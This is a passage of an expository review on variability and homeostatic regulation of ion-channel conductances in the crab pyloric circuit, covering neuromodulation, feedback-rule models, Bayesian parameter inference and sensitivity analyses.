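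The experimenters chose two crab GM neurons that don't normally inhibit each other. They used a computer to give each neuron an artificial inhibitory synapse from the other and an artificial I_H. They could then turn the same pair of cells into a different circuit by changing g_syn, the strength of the synapse, or g_h, the maximal conductance of the artificial I_H.

Grashow, Brookings and Marder varied g_syn and g_h over a grid of values and mapped the activity each combination produced. The two neurons burst in alternation in some regions of the map but not in others. The researchers then repeated the mapping with serotonin or with oxotremorine, a drug that acts on one class of acetylcholine receptor. Both substances excite an isolated GM neuron, but by different mechanisms.

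Each substance enlarged the region of alternating bursts and, on average, made the bursts more frequent. Most circuits sped up, but those with certain combinations of g_syn and g_h slowed down. Grashow and her colleagues compare these exceptions to patients who react abnormally to a drug that helps most people.

The varied crashes suggest that differently built circuits can respond differently, but this is stronger evidence because the experimenters knew what they had changed. It is also evidence against a simple version of Szűcs and Selverston's argument, since most of these circuits responded in the same direction despite their different conductances. However, the neurons' own currents differed from crab to crab in ways that nobody measured, and a pair of cells with two adjustable numbers is far simpler than the pyloric circuit.

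### Two peptides instead of one

A mixture of modulators might hide differences between circuits that a single modulator could expose. Several peptides activate I_MI, each through its own receptors. Suppose the I_MI that one peptide activates in LP has a standard deviation across crabs of 40% of its mean, and that a second peptide's effect varies just as much but independently. If each peptide supplied half the current, the standard deviation of the total would be 40%/√2, or about 28% of the mean, because a crab with few receptors for one peptide often has more for the other.

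Schneider, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, tested whether the crab's pyloric rhythm varies less between animals when peptides are applied to the circuit in combination rather than singly. Combinations reduced the variation at an intermediate concentration of 30 nanomolar, but not at 1 nanomolar, which is barely enough to have an effect, or at 1 micromolar, which saturates the response.

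The failure at saturating doses makes sense, since one peptide may already activate nearly all the I_MI it can, leaving little for a second to add. But when Schneider and colleagues isolated a single type of neuron, the mixture did not reduce the differences between crabs. Averaging within each cell, as in the calculation above, therefore can't be the whole explanation. The effect may arise from how the neurons interact.

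A living crab's ganglion normally receives many modulators at once, so experiments in plain saline, or with one peptide at a high dose, may make circuits behave more differently from one another than they do in the animal. The conductances could still vary just as widely in the animal, with the mixture of modulators reducing the effect of those differences.

### What one response can reveal

Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) studied model circuits in *Circuit stability to perturbations reveals hidden variability in the balance of intrinsic and synaptic conductances*. Circuits with similar activity can differ in how much they depend on the neurons' own conductances and on the synapses between them. How well each circuit withstands a disturbance can reveal this difference.

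A disturbance can reveal differences between the two PD neurons described earlier, which have the same total potassium conductance but different amounts of A-current. Blocking the A-current lowers the total by 2 units in one neuron and by 8 in the other. The drop gives each neuron's A-current, and subtracting it from the total gives the remaining potassium conductance. Similarly, if a rhythm's period depended on the sum of a synaptic and an intrinsic contribution, a drug that halved the synaptic contribution would reveal both.

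If there were two intrinsic contributions, the same drug would reveal only their sum. To separate them, the experimenter would need a second disturbance that affects them differently, since other doses of the first drug wouldn't help in this example. The calculation also assumes that the experimenter knows exactly what the disturbance does, which is rarely true of heat or acid.

### Fewer circuits, or only sorted ones

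A disturbance reduces the number of workable circuits only if the animal has to withstand it. A *C. borealis* whose pyloric rhythm failed at 15 °C would probably do badly in shallow water, so the ordinary range of temperatures rules out some parameter sets. Crashes at 31 °C show that circuits differ but don't rule any out, because all of them are good enough for a crab.

The reduction from the ordinary range appears real but modest. Of the 1,270 model neurons that burst at 23.5 °C, about 41% met both requirements that Tang and colleagues set for lower temperatures. Marder and colleagues write that relatively few combinations of conductances and Q10s work across a range of temperatures, although the title of one paper they cite for this begins *Many parameter sets*. Both descriptions can be true, because the combinations that work can be numerous and still be a small fraction of those possible.

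Further requirements would cut the number again. If heat, acid and three modulators each independently ruled out 59% of circuits, about 1.2% would pass all five tests, leaving more than 5,000 of the 452,516 circuits that Prinz and colleagues found in 2004. The tests probably aren't independent, because a circuit that withstands alkali also tends to withstand acid, which would let more survive. But a crab has far more than three modulators, and some could rule out much more than 59%.

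The temperature experiments suggest that the balance between opposing currents matters more than the size of either. The circuits that survive heat may therefore have similar ratios of I_H to the A-current but different amounts of each. Testing this would require measuring a crab's conductances and then observing how the same crab's circuit fails. Tang and colleagues measured currents in 2010 and failures in 2012, but in different animals.

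## Feedback rules that keep each neuron working

A crab's neurons replace their ion channels every few hours to weeks, yet they have to reach one of the many workable sets of conductances and stay among them for years. Many neurobiologists favour the idea that each cell keeps adjusting its channels until its activity reaches a target, rather than storing a fixed, correct value for every conductance. A thermostat similarly holds a room at 20 °C without any record of how much heat the room needs.

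In 1993, LeMasson, Marder and Abbott published a model neuron that regulates its own conductances. Calcium enters an active neuron through voltage-dependent channels, so the concentration inside the cell roughly follows its average activity. When this concentration moved away from a target value, the model adjusted its inward and outward conductances to bring it back. This feedback could maintain bursting and restore it after a disturbance.

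The model did not explain why crabs differ, because it reached the same conductances from a range of starting points. By contrast, the conductances in a 1998 model by Liu, Golowasch, Marder and Abbott varied so much that some model neurons were unstable. That model used three calcium sensors, which responded to fast, slow and average changes.

### Correlations from the rule itself

O'Leary, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Correlations in ion channel expression emerge from homeostatic tuning rules*, gave each conductance its own speed of adjustment. In their simpler models, conductance number i changes according to

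τ_i dg_i/dt = g_i (Ca_target − Ca)

Here Ca is the calcium concentration and τ_i is a time constant whose smaller magnitude means faster adjustment. A negative τ_i makes the conductance shrink when calcium is low, which suits an outward current. Because each conductance changes in proportion to its own size, two conductances stay linked as they grow. If the first adjusts twice as fast as the second, it will have grown a hundredfold by the time the second has grown tenfold.

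O'Leary and his colleagues then tested whether the feedback rule produced the correlations or bursting itself required them. They started 9,370 neurons of the 1998 model with random conductances, and 8,087 settled with all three sensors on target. They also generated two million random neurons without feedback and kept the 8,638 whose activity came within 10% of the same targets. Both groups contained a wide variety of bursting neurons, but the regulated group had a distinctive pattern of correlations between conductances, while the random group had much less structure.

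This would explain why Taylor, Goaillard and Marder found no strong linear correlations in their population of working LP models. They accepted any set of conductances that worked, whereas a feedback rule reaches only some of those sets. The correlations in real neurons may therefore reflect how a cell adjusts its channels more than which combinations would work.

The rule also tolerated errors. When O'Leary and colleagues reversed the direction in which the 1998 model adjusted the A-current, 77% of the neurons still settled, compared with 86% before. These neurons reached the same activity with a different distribution of conductances.

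### Adding messenger RNA

A year later, O’Leary, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Cell Types, Network Homeostasis, and Pathological Compensation*, based a rule on how cells make channels. Each channel type has an mRNA level m_i and a conductance g_i, in scaled units:

τ_i dm_i/dt = Ca_target − Ca

τ_g dg_i/dt = m_i − g_i

While calcium is below target, every mRNA level rises, each at its own speed. Each conductance follows its mRNA with a delay set by τ_g. The changes stop only when calcium is at its target and every conductance has caught up with its mRNA.

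O'Leary and colleagues suppose that the cell makes a regulator molecule at a rate that depends on calcium and breaks it down at a constant rate. The amount of regulator holds steady at only one calcium concentration, where the two rates are equal. That concentration is the target. The chemistry of the enzymes involved would set it, so the cell would not need to store it as a number.

Suppose a neuron has two channel types, and the mRNA for the first changes twice as fast as the mRNA for the second. Both respond to the same calcium error, so whenever the second gains 1 unit, the first gains 2. If they start at 1 and 2 units, then after the second has gained s units they stand at

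g_1 = 1 + 2s and g_2 = 2 + s

once the conductances have caught up. Assume, to keep the arithmetic simple, that calcium reaches its target when the two conductances add up to 90. Then 3 + 3s = 90, so s = 29, and the neuron ends with conductances of 59 and 31. The table compares this hypothetical neuron with two others that follow the same rule.

| Neuron | Starting values | Total needed | Final values | Ratio |
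|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 2 | 90 | 59 and 31 | 1.9 |
| Leakier membrane | 1 and 2 | 180 | 119 and 61 | 2.0 |
| Large starting values | 10 and 50 | 90 | 30 and 60 | 0.5 |

The first two neurons differ about twofold in both conductances, but the ratio hardly changes. On a graph of g_1 against g_2, many such neurons would be spread widely along a straight line and lie close to it, much like the channel mRNA in crabs. The third neuron shows why the starting values have to be small. In general, the ratio of two final conductances approaches τ_2/τ_1 as the growth from feedback becomes large relative to the starting values.

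O'Leary and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model neuron with seven regulated conductances. They varied its leak, which the rule did not control, over a hundredfold range. Across 20 runs, the final conductances differed several-fold, but all the neurons burst in a similar way. In this model, the time constants, which set how fast each conductance adjusts, define the cell type. Other sets of time constants produced four more types of neuron from the same seven channels, including one that fired steadily and one that burst only in response to a stimulus.

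All the channels in a cell have to share one calcium target. If two regulators have slightly different targets, at least one always registers an error, and the error accumulates. In a simulation with one inward and one outward conductance, this mismatch made both grow without limit. O'Leary and colleagues conclude that a neuron using this kind of control may need a single master regulator for all its channels, which experimenters could look for.

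### Recovery after decentralization

The main evidence for such feedback in the ganglion comes from neurons that have lost their inputs. When experimenters isolate pyloric neurons in a dish, the cells at first fall silent and fire steadily only when injected with current. After three days in culture, the same current makes them fire in bursts. The neurons have no synaptic partners, so the change must come from within each cell or from its response to the culture conditions.

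Whole ganglia can recover too. In many decentralization experiments, the pyloric rhythm stops, returns in temporary episodes called bouts, and then stabilizes. *Reducing the maximal calcium conductance in models of the pyloric network* (Tang, Hudson and Prinz, 2012) describes bouts starting within hours, while other accounts put full recovery at several days. The recovered circuit often has different conductances from the original, as expected if feedback restores activity but not particular conductance values.

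Hamood and colleagues found less recovery in the crab, where decentralization usually slows the rhythm without stopping it. The 19 decentralized ganglia they kept for five or six days continued at a slow, fairly stable rate and did not return to their original frequency. Both decentralized ganglia and those with intact inputs had bouts of faster activity, but the bouts started earlier and were more frequent after decentralization. At least in these crabs, losing the inputs seems to have changed the neurons' excitability without restoring the original rhythm.

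In the model that Tang, Hudson and Prinz used, a decentralized neuron's slow voltage swings stop, so less calcium enters. The calcium sensor responds by increasing the neuron's maximal calcium conductance until bouts begin. A second compensatory mechanism starts later and completes the recovery. When they limited how far the calcium conductance could grow, the gaps between bouts lengthened, and a low enough limit prevented both the bouts and the recovery.

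The modelers wanted to explain an unpublished experiment in which an enzyme that breaks down part of the material around the neurons prevented recovery but didn't affect the normal rhythm. The model shows that interfering with one calcium current could be enough to produce this result. It explains the bouts better than the final recovery, because it relies on a separate mechanism that starts later to make the rhythm permanent.

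Thoby-Brisson and Simmers reported in 2000 that recovery also requires the cell to make new RNA during a critical period. This fits a rule that works through mRNA but does not show what triggers the change. Decentralization both removes neuromodulators and reduces activity, so either could be the signal. Golowasch's group has modelled the crab's recovery using both signals, and the 2019 paper *Ionic current correlations are ubiquitous across phyla* presents that combination as an alternative to a rule based on activity alone.

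### When compensation does harm

Feedback that restores a neuron's average calcium does not always restore its function. In 2014, O'Leary and colleagues let model neurons settle, deleted one type of channel from each, and let the feedback rule adjust the remaining channels.

| Normal activity | Deleted conductance | Immediate effect | After compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting | I_H | silent | bursting |
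| Bursting | slow calcium | faster bursting or silence | bursting |
| Bursting | transient calcium | silent | steady firing |
| Steady firing | slow calcium | slightly altered rate | rate corrected |
| Steady firing | transient calcium | faster firing | silent |

Deleting the channel made the last neuron fire too fast, and the feedback rule then made things worse by silencing it. Average calcium returned to its target in all these cases, so someone who measured only calcium would have judged every compensation a success.

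The failures occur because deleting a calcium channel changes how much calcium enters during a given pattern of activity, so the old calcium target now corresponds to a different pattern. Other channels can take over from I_H because their functions overlap with it, but a calcium channel also supplies the signal the feedback depends on.

Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020), in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, found a similar trade-off in models of growing neurons. Growth has destabilising effects, which a juvenile lobster's neurons must also withstand. In the models, feedback from average calcium could offset these effects by adjusting several conductances together, but this mechanism was vulnerable to the loss of particular channels.

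Even without a deletion, the time constants that let a neuron build its conductances may be poor at maintaining its activity. O'Leary and colleagues added a leak to a model pacemaker that burst every 123 milliseconds, and after compensation its period was 181 milliseconds. They tried 38,400 sets of time constants and found one that kept the period at 129 milliseconds. That set moved three conductances in the opposite direction to the others, and it could not have built the neuron from small starting conductances. A real neuron may therefore need to change its rule as it matures.

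### Keeping three neurons in order

O'Leary and colleagues also applied their rule to a model pyloric circuit in which each cell adjusted its own channels and synapses. They ran it 507 times from random starting conductances, and 99.6% of the runs produced a stable rhythm in the order PD, LP, PY. Adding a leak to the pacemaker stopped nearly all of these rhythms, but 93.5% of the circuits recovered with the leak still in place.

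This is a little surprising, because a neuron's average calcium does not depend on the order in which the three neurons fire. If LP and PY swapped places in the cycle but kept their burst lengths and firing rates, the average in each cell could stay the same. A rule that acts separately in each cell would then have no error to correct.

Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, investigated this with much simpler neurons. Each of their three cells has an output o between 0 and 1, and counts as bursting while o is above 0.5. An adjustable number θ sets its excitability. In the simplest version of their feedback, θ changes according to

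τ dθ/dt = B − o

where B is the target. A neuron that is less active than its target becomes more excitable, and one that is too active becomes less so.

They ran the study in three steps.

1. A search program that copied, mutated and selected circuits produced 100 with the correct firing order and timing close to that of real lobsters. Fifteen numbers defined each circuit, and seven of these ranged over more than 94% of the values allowed.
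2. For each circuit, the program searched five times for a feedback rule that would adjust the excitability of LP and PD. It could choose the targets, how precisely the neurons had to meet them, the speed of adjustment and the period over which to average activity.
3. Stolting and Beer set the two excitabilities to 36 different combinations of wrong values, let the rule run, and checked whether the pyloric order returned.

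For 71 circuits, at least one rule restored the order from every starting point. For another 26, the best rules worked from only some starting points, and for the last three, the search found no rule that worked.

To explain the difference, Stolting and Beer varied the excitability of LP and PD across the whole allowed range and recorded each neuron's average activity. If, for example, average outputs of 0.3 in LP and 0.4 in PD occur only when the circuit fires in the right order, a rule with those targets can settle only in a working circuit, even though neither neuron receives information about the order. If a circuit that fires in the wrong order has the same averages, the rule may settle there instead.

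By this analysis, 80 of the 100 circuits had suitable targets. In 14 others, average activity in working and failed versions of the circuit overlapped too much for perfect regulation. In one circuit, making LP more excitable lowered its average activity throughout the working region, so the feedback drove the circuit away from the correct rhythm. A few circuits did not follow the predictions, in some cases because their excitabilities cycled slowly without settling.

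Recovery improved considerably when the rule could also adjust PY. With three averages to match, 99 of the 100 circuits could recover from all 27 disturbances that Stolting and Beer tried. Adjusting more neurons also creates more ways to fail, but here the extra information from the third average mattered more.

Crabs with different conductances presumably inherit much the same feedback mechanisms, so a rule that suits only one circuit would be of little use. Stolting and Beer compared the 80 circuits in pairs and found that 96.7% of the pairs had at least one set of targets that worked for both circuits. In a second collection, selected for firing order but not for realistic timing, the figure was 69.2%. These results make a common rule plausible, though they don't guarantee that one set of targets would work for every circuit.

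The model's simplicity limits what it can show about a crab. Its neurons have no spikes, calcium or separate ion channels. Its simulations also leave out random noise, which could blur the difference between working and failed circuits. The feedback was at least 50 times slower than the neurons' own dynamics, whereas real compensation takes hours or days in a circuit that cycles every second. Stolting and Beer also disturbed only the excitabilities that the rule could correct. Decentralization changes synapses and many currents at once, and the feedback may be unable to adjust some of them.

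The model suggests that bouts could occur when a recovering circuit temporarily fires in the right order before its neurons reach their targets, then loses the rhythm as they continue to adjust. If so, average activity during a bout should differ from average activity after the rhythm stabilises. Experimenters could check this with long recordings from the same ganglion.

### Looking for the rule in the animal

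If crabs do regulate towards targets, finding the shared rule could explain more than measuring one crab's conductances, which describe only that crab on that day. The rule could account for the differences between crabs, the correlations within a cell type and the response to a lasting disturbance.

Even with the rule, the parameter set is still necessary. To build their pyloric circuit, O'Leary and colleagues first tuned a set of conductances by hand until it produced a realistic rhythm. They then converted those values into time constants, which they also tuned. The rule needs about as many numbers as there are conductances, and in this case most of the information came from a parameter set that already worked. Predicting how a particular crab's circuit will respond to heat in the next ten minutes would still require knowing its current conductances, because the feedback is too slow to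 change them much in that time.

Experiments support the general idea of regulation more strongly than they support this particular rule. The most direct test in the ganglion used neurons that had lost their synaptic and modulatory inputs. According to *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*, a 2023 review, artificially restoring the neurons' activity patterns brought back most of the correlations between channel mRNAs. Because the inputs were still missing, this is good evidence that activity influences the correlations. It doesn't show that calcium carries the signal or that mRNA changes in proportion to a calcium error.

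Other results are harder to reconcile with a rule based only on activity. *Ionic current correlations are ubiquitous across phyla* cites unpublished work by Salloum and Golowasch, who found that correlations between currents disappeared about two hours after they removed neuromodulators. That seems fast for a process that has to change mRNA levels and then replace channels. Neuromodulators might instead act on channels already in the membrane, so that activity would control the mRNA while modulators control the currents.

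MacLean, Zhang and colleagues found a link between two channels that did not depend on the neuron's activity. In 2003 they injected lobster PD neurons with *shal* RNA. The A-current grew, but so did I_H, and the neurons' firing hardly changed. I_H also grew when they injected RNA for a defective *shal* channel that carried no current. Since this channel could not have altered the neuron's activity directly, something other than a calcium error must have raised I_H.

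Work on fruit flies suggests the same thing. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* (2019) proposes that losing the *Shal* channel triggers a response specific to that channel, in addition to feedback from activity. A neuron with both systems could reach the same firing rate with many combinations of channels, as crab neurons do, but a single calcium sensor would not explain which one it reached.

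The leak conductance raises another difficulty for the 2014 model. In the model, neurons of one type start with small conductances and differ mainly in their leak, so leakier cells should end up with more of the regulated channels. Measurements in crustacean and mammalian neurons have found no such correlation. *Ionic current correlations are ubiquitous across phyla* notes that the measured leak may combine several kinds of channel, which could hide a relationship.

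O'Leary and colleagues proposed a more direct test of their rule. If two channel mRNAs vary together across neurons of one type, the slope of the line relating them should equal the ratio of the rates at which the cell produces them. Schulz and his colleagues had already measured such slopes in crabs, for example between *shaw* and *shab* in LP, but in 2014 O'Leary and colleagues knew of nobody who had measured the production rates in single neurons.

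## What recordings can and cannot pin down in a model of the circuit

Experimenters usually measure only a few conductances in any one crab. Modellers estimate the rest by working backwards from the recorded activity. The 2004 search did this by building twenty million model circuits and keeping those that passed a test. Newer methods can vary all the conductances together, which better shows how far a recording narrows the possible combinations.

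### Learning from simulations

In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020), Gonçalves and colleagues used Bayesian inference, which calculates how probable each parameter set is once the data are known:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ)

Here θ is a parameter set and x is a list of measurements from the recording. The prior, p(θ), describes which parameter sets seemed plausible beforehand. The posterior, p(θ | x), is high for parameter sets that fit both the prior and the recording.

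The middle term, the probability that a circuit with parameters θ would produce the measurements x, is hard to calculate. Countless voltage traces share the same period and burst lengths, and an exact calculation would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Gonçalves and colleagues avoided this calculation by training an artificial neural network on simulations.

1. They drew a random parameter set from the prior.
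2. They simulated a circuit with those parameters and measured its rhythm.
3. They repeated this millions of times, which gave them a long list of measurements paired with the parameters that produced them.
4. They trained the network to take measurements as its input and return a probability distribution over parameter sets. Training adjusted the network so that it gave as much probability as possible to the parameters that had really produced each set of measurements.
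5. They gave the trained network the measurements from a real recording. The distribution it returned was their estimate of the posterior.

The network learns both from circuits whose rhythm matches the recording and from circuits whose rhythm doesn't. Unlike a search for the best fit, it returns a whole distribution of parameter values. Gonçalves and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model of a single neuron with eight parameters. A genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects parameter sets, found solutions that fitted the data just as well, but they all came from small parts of the region that the network identified. A modeller with only those solutions would have thought that the data constrained the parameters much more tightly than they do.

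The result also depends on what the modeller measures. When the network received only the spike count, it returned model neurons that fired the right number of spikes at the wrong times. Adding six voltage measurements narrowed the range of parameters considerably, though some parameters remained loosely constrained.

### A pyloric model with 31 parameters

Gonçalves and colleagues used the three-cell pyloric model from 2004 with a little random noise added. They varied all 31 of its conductances freely, which had not been feasible with a grid search.

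All three cells burst in only 174,000 of the 18.5 million simulations, or just under 1%, and these were used to train the network. The recording came from the motor nerves of a decentralized crab ganglion at 11 °C. It was described by the 15 features from 2004 and three more that excluded circuits with long voltage plateaus.

Many individual conductances could take almost any value in the permitted range. Gonçalves and colleagues picked two very different parameter sets that both matched the recording closely on every feature, and asked whether a circuit could change gradually from one to the other without losing its rhythm. A growing lobster's circuit could not make that change if the two sets lay in separate regions of working parameters.

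They searched for a path γ between the two sets, with s running from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, that minimised

∫ −log p(γ(s) | x) ‖γ′(s)‖ ds

The path search penalised both improbable parameter sets and long detours. Along the resulting path, the rhythm hardly changed, although the conductances changed a great deal. But when the parameters were moved at a right angle to the path, in the direction in which the probability fell fastest, the circuit stopped producing a pyloric rhythm after only 1/27 of the path's length.

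The failed circuit still appeared among the working ones on graphs that compared two parameters at a time, so checking every conductance, or even every pair of conductances, against its normal range would not have revealed the problem.

One path shows that two parameter sets are connected, but not that all the sets are. Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs can miss an isolated group of working circuits. The posterior also describes only this model, which keeps the simplifications of the 2004 circuit. If those simplifications matter, a crab's conductances could lie outside the posterior.

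### Weak correlations and precise tuning

When Gonçalves and colleagues drew each parameter separately from its own posterior distribution, the resulting circuits rarely produced a pyloric rhythm. The parameters therefore have to be tuned to one another, even though nearly every pair was only weakly correlated across the parameter sets in the posterior.

They then took one working circuit, fixed 29 of its parameters and varied the other two. Now only a narrow band of values worked, and the two parameters were often strongly correlated within it. They repeated this for 500 circuits and averaged the results. The correlations were strongest between conductances in the same neuron and mostly weak between those in different neurons.

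A simple case shows how weak correlations and precise tuning can go together. Suppose that a circuit has n conductances, half inward and half outward, and works only when the two halves have equal totals. Suppose also that the conductances would otherwise vary independently, each with the same bell-shaped spread. If all but one inward and one outward conductance are fixed, those two have to rise together exactly, so their correlation is 1. Across all working circuits, it is only

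1/(n − 1)

That is 0.33 for four conductances and about 0.03 for thirty. The circuit still needs exact tuning, but any of the other 28 conductances can make up for a change in one.

If the pyloric model is roughly right, the need to produce a rhythm would create only weak correlations across crabs. This supports the idea that the strong correlations found in real neurons come from a feedback rule.

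The correlations found with other parameters held fixed agree with some experiments. In all three model cells, a larger A-current went with a larger I_H, as in living PD neurons injected with *shal* RNA. The model also showed that I_H can compensate for a change in the inhibition a cell receives, as dynamic-clamp experiments had found. The model can explain why it is useful for the A-current and I_H to rise together, but not how the cell links them.

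### Steep and flat directions

Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, measured how quickly a circuit's performance declines as its parameters move away from their best values. One of their examples is a three-cell pyloric model with 20 parameters that set the number of each type of channel. They defined performance, F, as how closely the period or the duty cycles matched a target. Near the best parameter set, θ*,

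F(θ) ≈ F_max − ½ Σ H_ij (θ_i − θ_i*)(θ_j − θ_j*)

where the sum runs over every pair of parameters i and j. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply performance curves downwards in each direction from its peak.

The eigenvectors of the Hessian are combinations of parameters that affect performance independently. Each has an eigenvalue, λ, that measures how steeply performance falls in that direction. Moving a distance d along it reduces performance by λd²/2, so the distance the parameters can move for a given loss is proportional to 1/√λ.

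In the pyloric model, the eigenvalues spanned a range of about 10^10. The parameters could therefore change about 100,000 times as far in the direction that affected performance least as in the direction that affected it most, for the same loss of performance. The eigenvalues were spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale, so there was no obvious point at which to divide the parameter combinations that matter from those that don't. If 20 eigenvalues were spaced exactly evenly over that range, each would be about 3.4 times smaller than the one before.

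A direction in parameter space usually combines changes to several parameters. Raising a sodium and a potassium conductance together might barely affect the rhythm, even if raising either alone would stop it. A flat direction therefore does not mean that the cell could do without one of its channels. Bauer and colleagues make the same point about genes in fruit fly embryos.

They use these results to argue against a common view of variation, which is that animals differ because evolution settles for circuits that are merely good enough. Suppose a population varies as much as it can while keeping its average performance at a certain level. The standard deviation along each direction is then √(T/λ), where T reflects how much loss the population tolerates. The average loss from each direction is

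½ λ × T/λ = T/2

The eigenvalue cancels, so variation along a flat direction lowers performance no more than variation along a steep one, even though the animals vary far more along the flat direction. Animals can therefore differ widely and still perform close to the optimum.

Bauer and colleagues also describe a case in which variation would be harmful. In an insect's compound eye, the spacing of the receptors also sets the size of the lenses, so disorder would blur the image, and the eye is accordingly almost as regular as a crystal. Light receptors in the human retina are arranged rather irregularly, and the team calculated that even a random arrangement would capture nearly as much information as a perfect lattice.

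The mathematical argument is convincing, but the pyloric example may exaggerate how freely the parameters of a crab's circuit can vary. If performance depends on one number, such as the period, 20 parameters can change slightly in 19 independent directions with almost no effect on performance. Bauer and colleagues say that there are flat directions beyond those this redundancy produces, and show this for an artificial network. But in the pyloric model, redundancy alone could explain much of the flatness. A living circuit must also meet other demands, such as tolerating heat, which could make some flat directions steeper.

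### Followers that burst, spike or stay silent

A recording of the rhythm may not show what kind of neurons produce it. In *Cellular Mechanisms of Phase Maintenance in a Pyloric Motif*, O'Brien, Weaver and colleagues (2025) built four versions of a three-cell circuit in which AB inhibits LP and PY. AB bursts on its own in every version. When isolated, LP and PY burst in the first version, stay silent in the second and fire steadily in the third. In the fourth, LP is silent and PY fires steadily.

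Each version could produce the order AB, LP, PY. Inhibition makes a silent cell fire one rebound burst and makes a steadily firing cell pause. With suitable parameters, either response gives a burst at the right time. O'Brien and colleagues found 20 settings for AB, with periods from 0.5 to 30 seconds. When the followers burst on their own, all three cells fired for about a third of the cycle at every period.

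An experimenter would have to isolate LP and PY to tell the versions apart. The versions also differ in their synapses. The inhibition from LP to PY is 50 nanosiemens in the first two versions and absent from the others, while the inhibition from PY to LP rises from 1 to 50 nanosiemens. The work therefore doesn't show that one fixed set of synapses suits every kind of follower.

The model also has some extremely steep directions. O'Brien and colleagues set the period by shifting the voltages at which two currents are half switched on, a potassium current and I_H. They chose values near a point where bursting gives way to silence or steady firing. Close to such a boundary, the length of a burst or a pause grows as

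1/√|α − α*|

where α is the voltage being adjusted and α* is its value at the boundary. Doubling the length therefore means reducing the distance to the boundary by a factor of four. To go from a period of 14.4 seconds to 30 seconds, the potassium current's half-activation voltage shifts by about 0.03 millivolts and that of I_H by about 0.00025 millivolts.

A living cell is unlikely to control its channels this precisely. The crab's normal periods of around a second require less extreme tuning. The cell model also comes from a leech heart neuron, sped up thirtyfold, so it is better evidence about what this kind of circuit can do than about the currents in LP and PY.

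### Changing the channels or the synapses

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) tests whether the pyloric rhythm depends more on the synapses or on each cell's intrinsic conductances. A genetic algorithm produced 100 versions of a three-cell model with similar rhythms and widely different parameters. Each cell has nine intrinsic conductances, including one for I_MI, so the model has 27 in total, plus seven synapses.

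The modellers changed one group of conductances at a time, multiplying each conductance by its own random factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. They increased δ from 0 to 1, where a conductance could take any value from zero to twice its original. For each value of δ, they tried many random changes and counted how often the rhythm persisted.

The modellers had too many traces to sort by hand, so they trained a classifier on 1,200 examples they had labelled with help from experimenters. The classifier combined the votes of 500 decision trees and misclassified about 2 to 3% of traces. The modellers kept only circuits for which it was at least 95% accurate.

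The 100 circuits differed in how much change they tolerated, but every one was more sensitive to changes in its intrinsic conductances than in its synapses. In one circuit, random changes to the intrinsic conductances stopped the cells from bursting, while random changes to the synapses slowed the rhythm and shifted its phases a little.

Part of the difference may come from changing 27 numbers in one case and seven in the other. If each change independently had a 3% chance of stopping the rhythm, the rhythm would survive seven changes 81% of the time and 27 changes 44% of the time. Maps for two of the circuits provide a fairer comparison because they vary only two conductances at once. The rhythm also survived over a larger area of these maps when the two conductances were synaptic, so the number of changes is probably not the whole explanation.

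Inhibition is also limited because a strong inhibitory synapse already holds the receiving cell near the synapse's reversal potential, so doubling its strength can't push the voltage much further. An excitatory synapse can have a larger effect if it depolarizes a cell enough to switch on the cell's own inward currents. The 2025 sensitivity study acknowledges that circuits dominated by excitation may depend more on their synapses, and the assessment published with it recommends tests in other kinds of circuit.

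The leech study seemed to show the opposite, since the relative strengths of the synapses largely set the timing of the heart motor neurons. The two results may be compatible, because the leech models had to match the timing in a particular animal, whereas a pyloric circuit passed if it burst in the right order, even if its phases had shifted. Synapses could considerably affect the exact timing of a rhythm without determining whether the rhythm occurs.

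The result is a problem for predicting the pyloric circuit's activity from a wiring diagram. Even a diagram that included the exact strength of every synapse would leave out the group of parameters that affects the rhythm more than synaptic strengths do.

### Variation within one recording

None of the 18 features that Gonçalves and colleagues used measures how much the rhythm varies from cycle to cycle. Sanchez-Martin, Elices and colleagues (2026), in *Burst-to-burst information resetting in sequential rhythmic neural activity*, studied this variation in 23 shore crabs. They timed the first and last spikes of each LP and PD burst and compared the intervals between these spikes.

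The delay between the end of the LP burst and the start of the PD burst was longer in longer cycles. Some correlation is expected because the delay is part of the cycle, but the length of the PD burst, which is also part of the cycle, showed no relationship with the period. Most of the variation from cycle to cycle therefore seems to occur in the delay after LP stops, when the PY neurons fire.

A long cycle did not predict a long delay in the next one, unless the rhythm was speeding up or slowing down over tens or hundreds of cycles. During such a drift, consecutive cycles resemble each other because both reflect the same trend. A modeller who ignored the drift could wrongly conclude that the timing of one cycle influences the timing of the next.

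These patterns could help distinguish models that share the same average rhythm. A parameter set could match all 18 features and still put the variation in the wrong part of the cycle. Sanchez-Martin and colleagues cite earlier modelling that attributes the link between the delay and the period partly to asymmetry between the synapses.

### Predicting voltage and finding the currents behind it

Researchers usually cannot check whether a fitted model has the right currents, because nobody knows the true ones. Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents*, solved this by supplying some of the currents themselves. Like Grashow, Brookings and Marder, they used the dynamic clamp to join two crab GM neurons through artificial inhibition and gave each an artificial I_H. The computer generated the synaptic currents, so the team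 had an exact record of them.

They also injected a noisy current into each cell, so that the recording covered more than one regular pattern. They then fitted a model based on the balance of currents across the membrane:

C dV/dt = u − I_int − I_syn

C is the membrane's capacitance, or its ability to store charge, and u is the injected noise. I_int is the sum of the cell's own currents, including the artificial I_H, and I_syn is the current from the other neuron. Small artificial neural networks calculated I_int and I_syn from recent voltages. During training, the model received the voltages and the noise but not the synaptic currents.

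Burghi and colleagues trained the model on about 165 seconds of data and tested it on another 27. In the test it received only the noise and generated both voltages itself. They scored its spikes from 0 (no overlap with the real ones) to 1 (a perfect match). The model scored about 0.73 when trained with a fast method that corrected it at every time step, and 0.80 with a slower method that let it run for short stretches before correcting it. At 0.73 it followed the bursts well but missed a few spikes within them.

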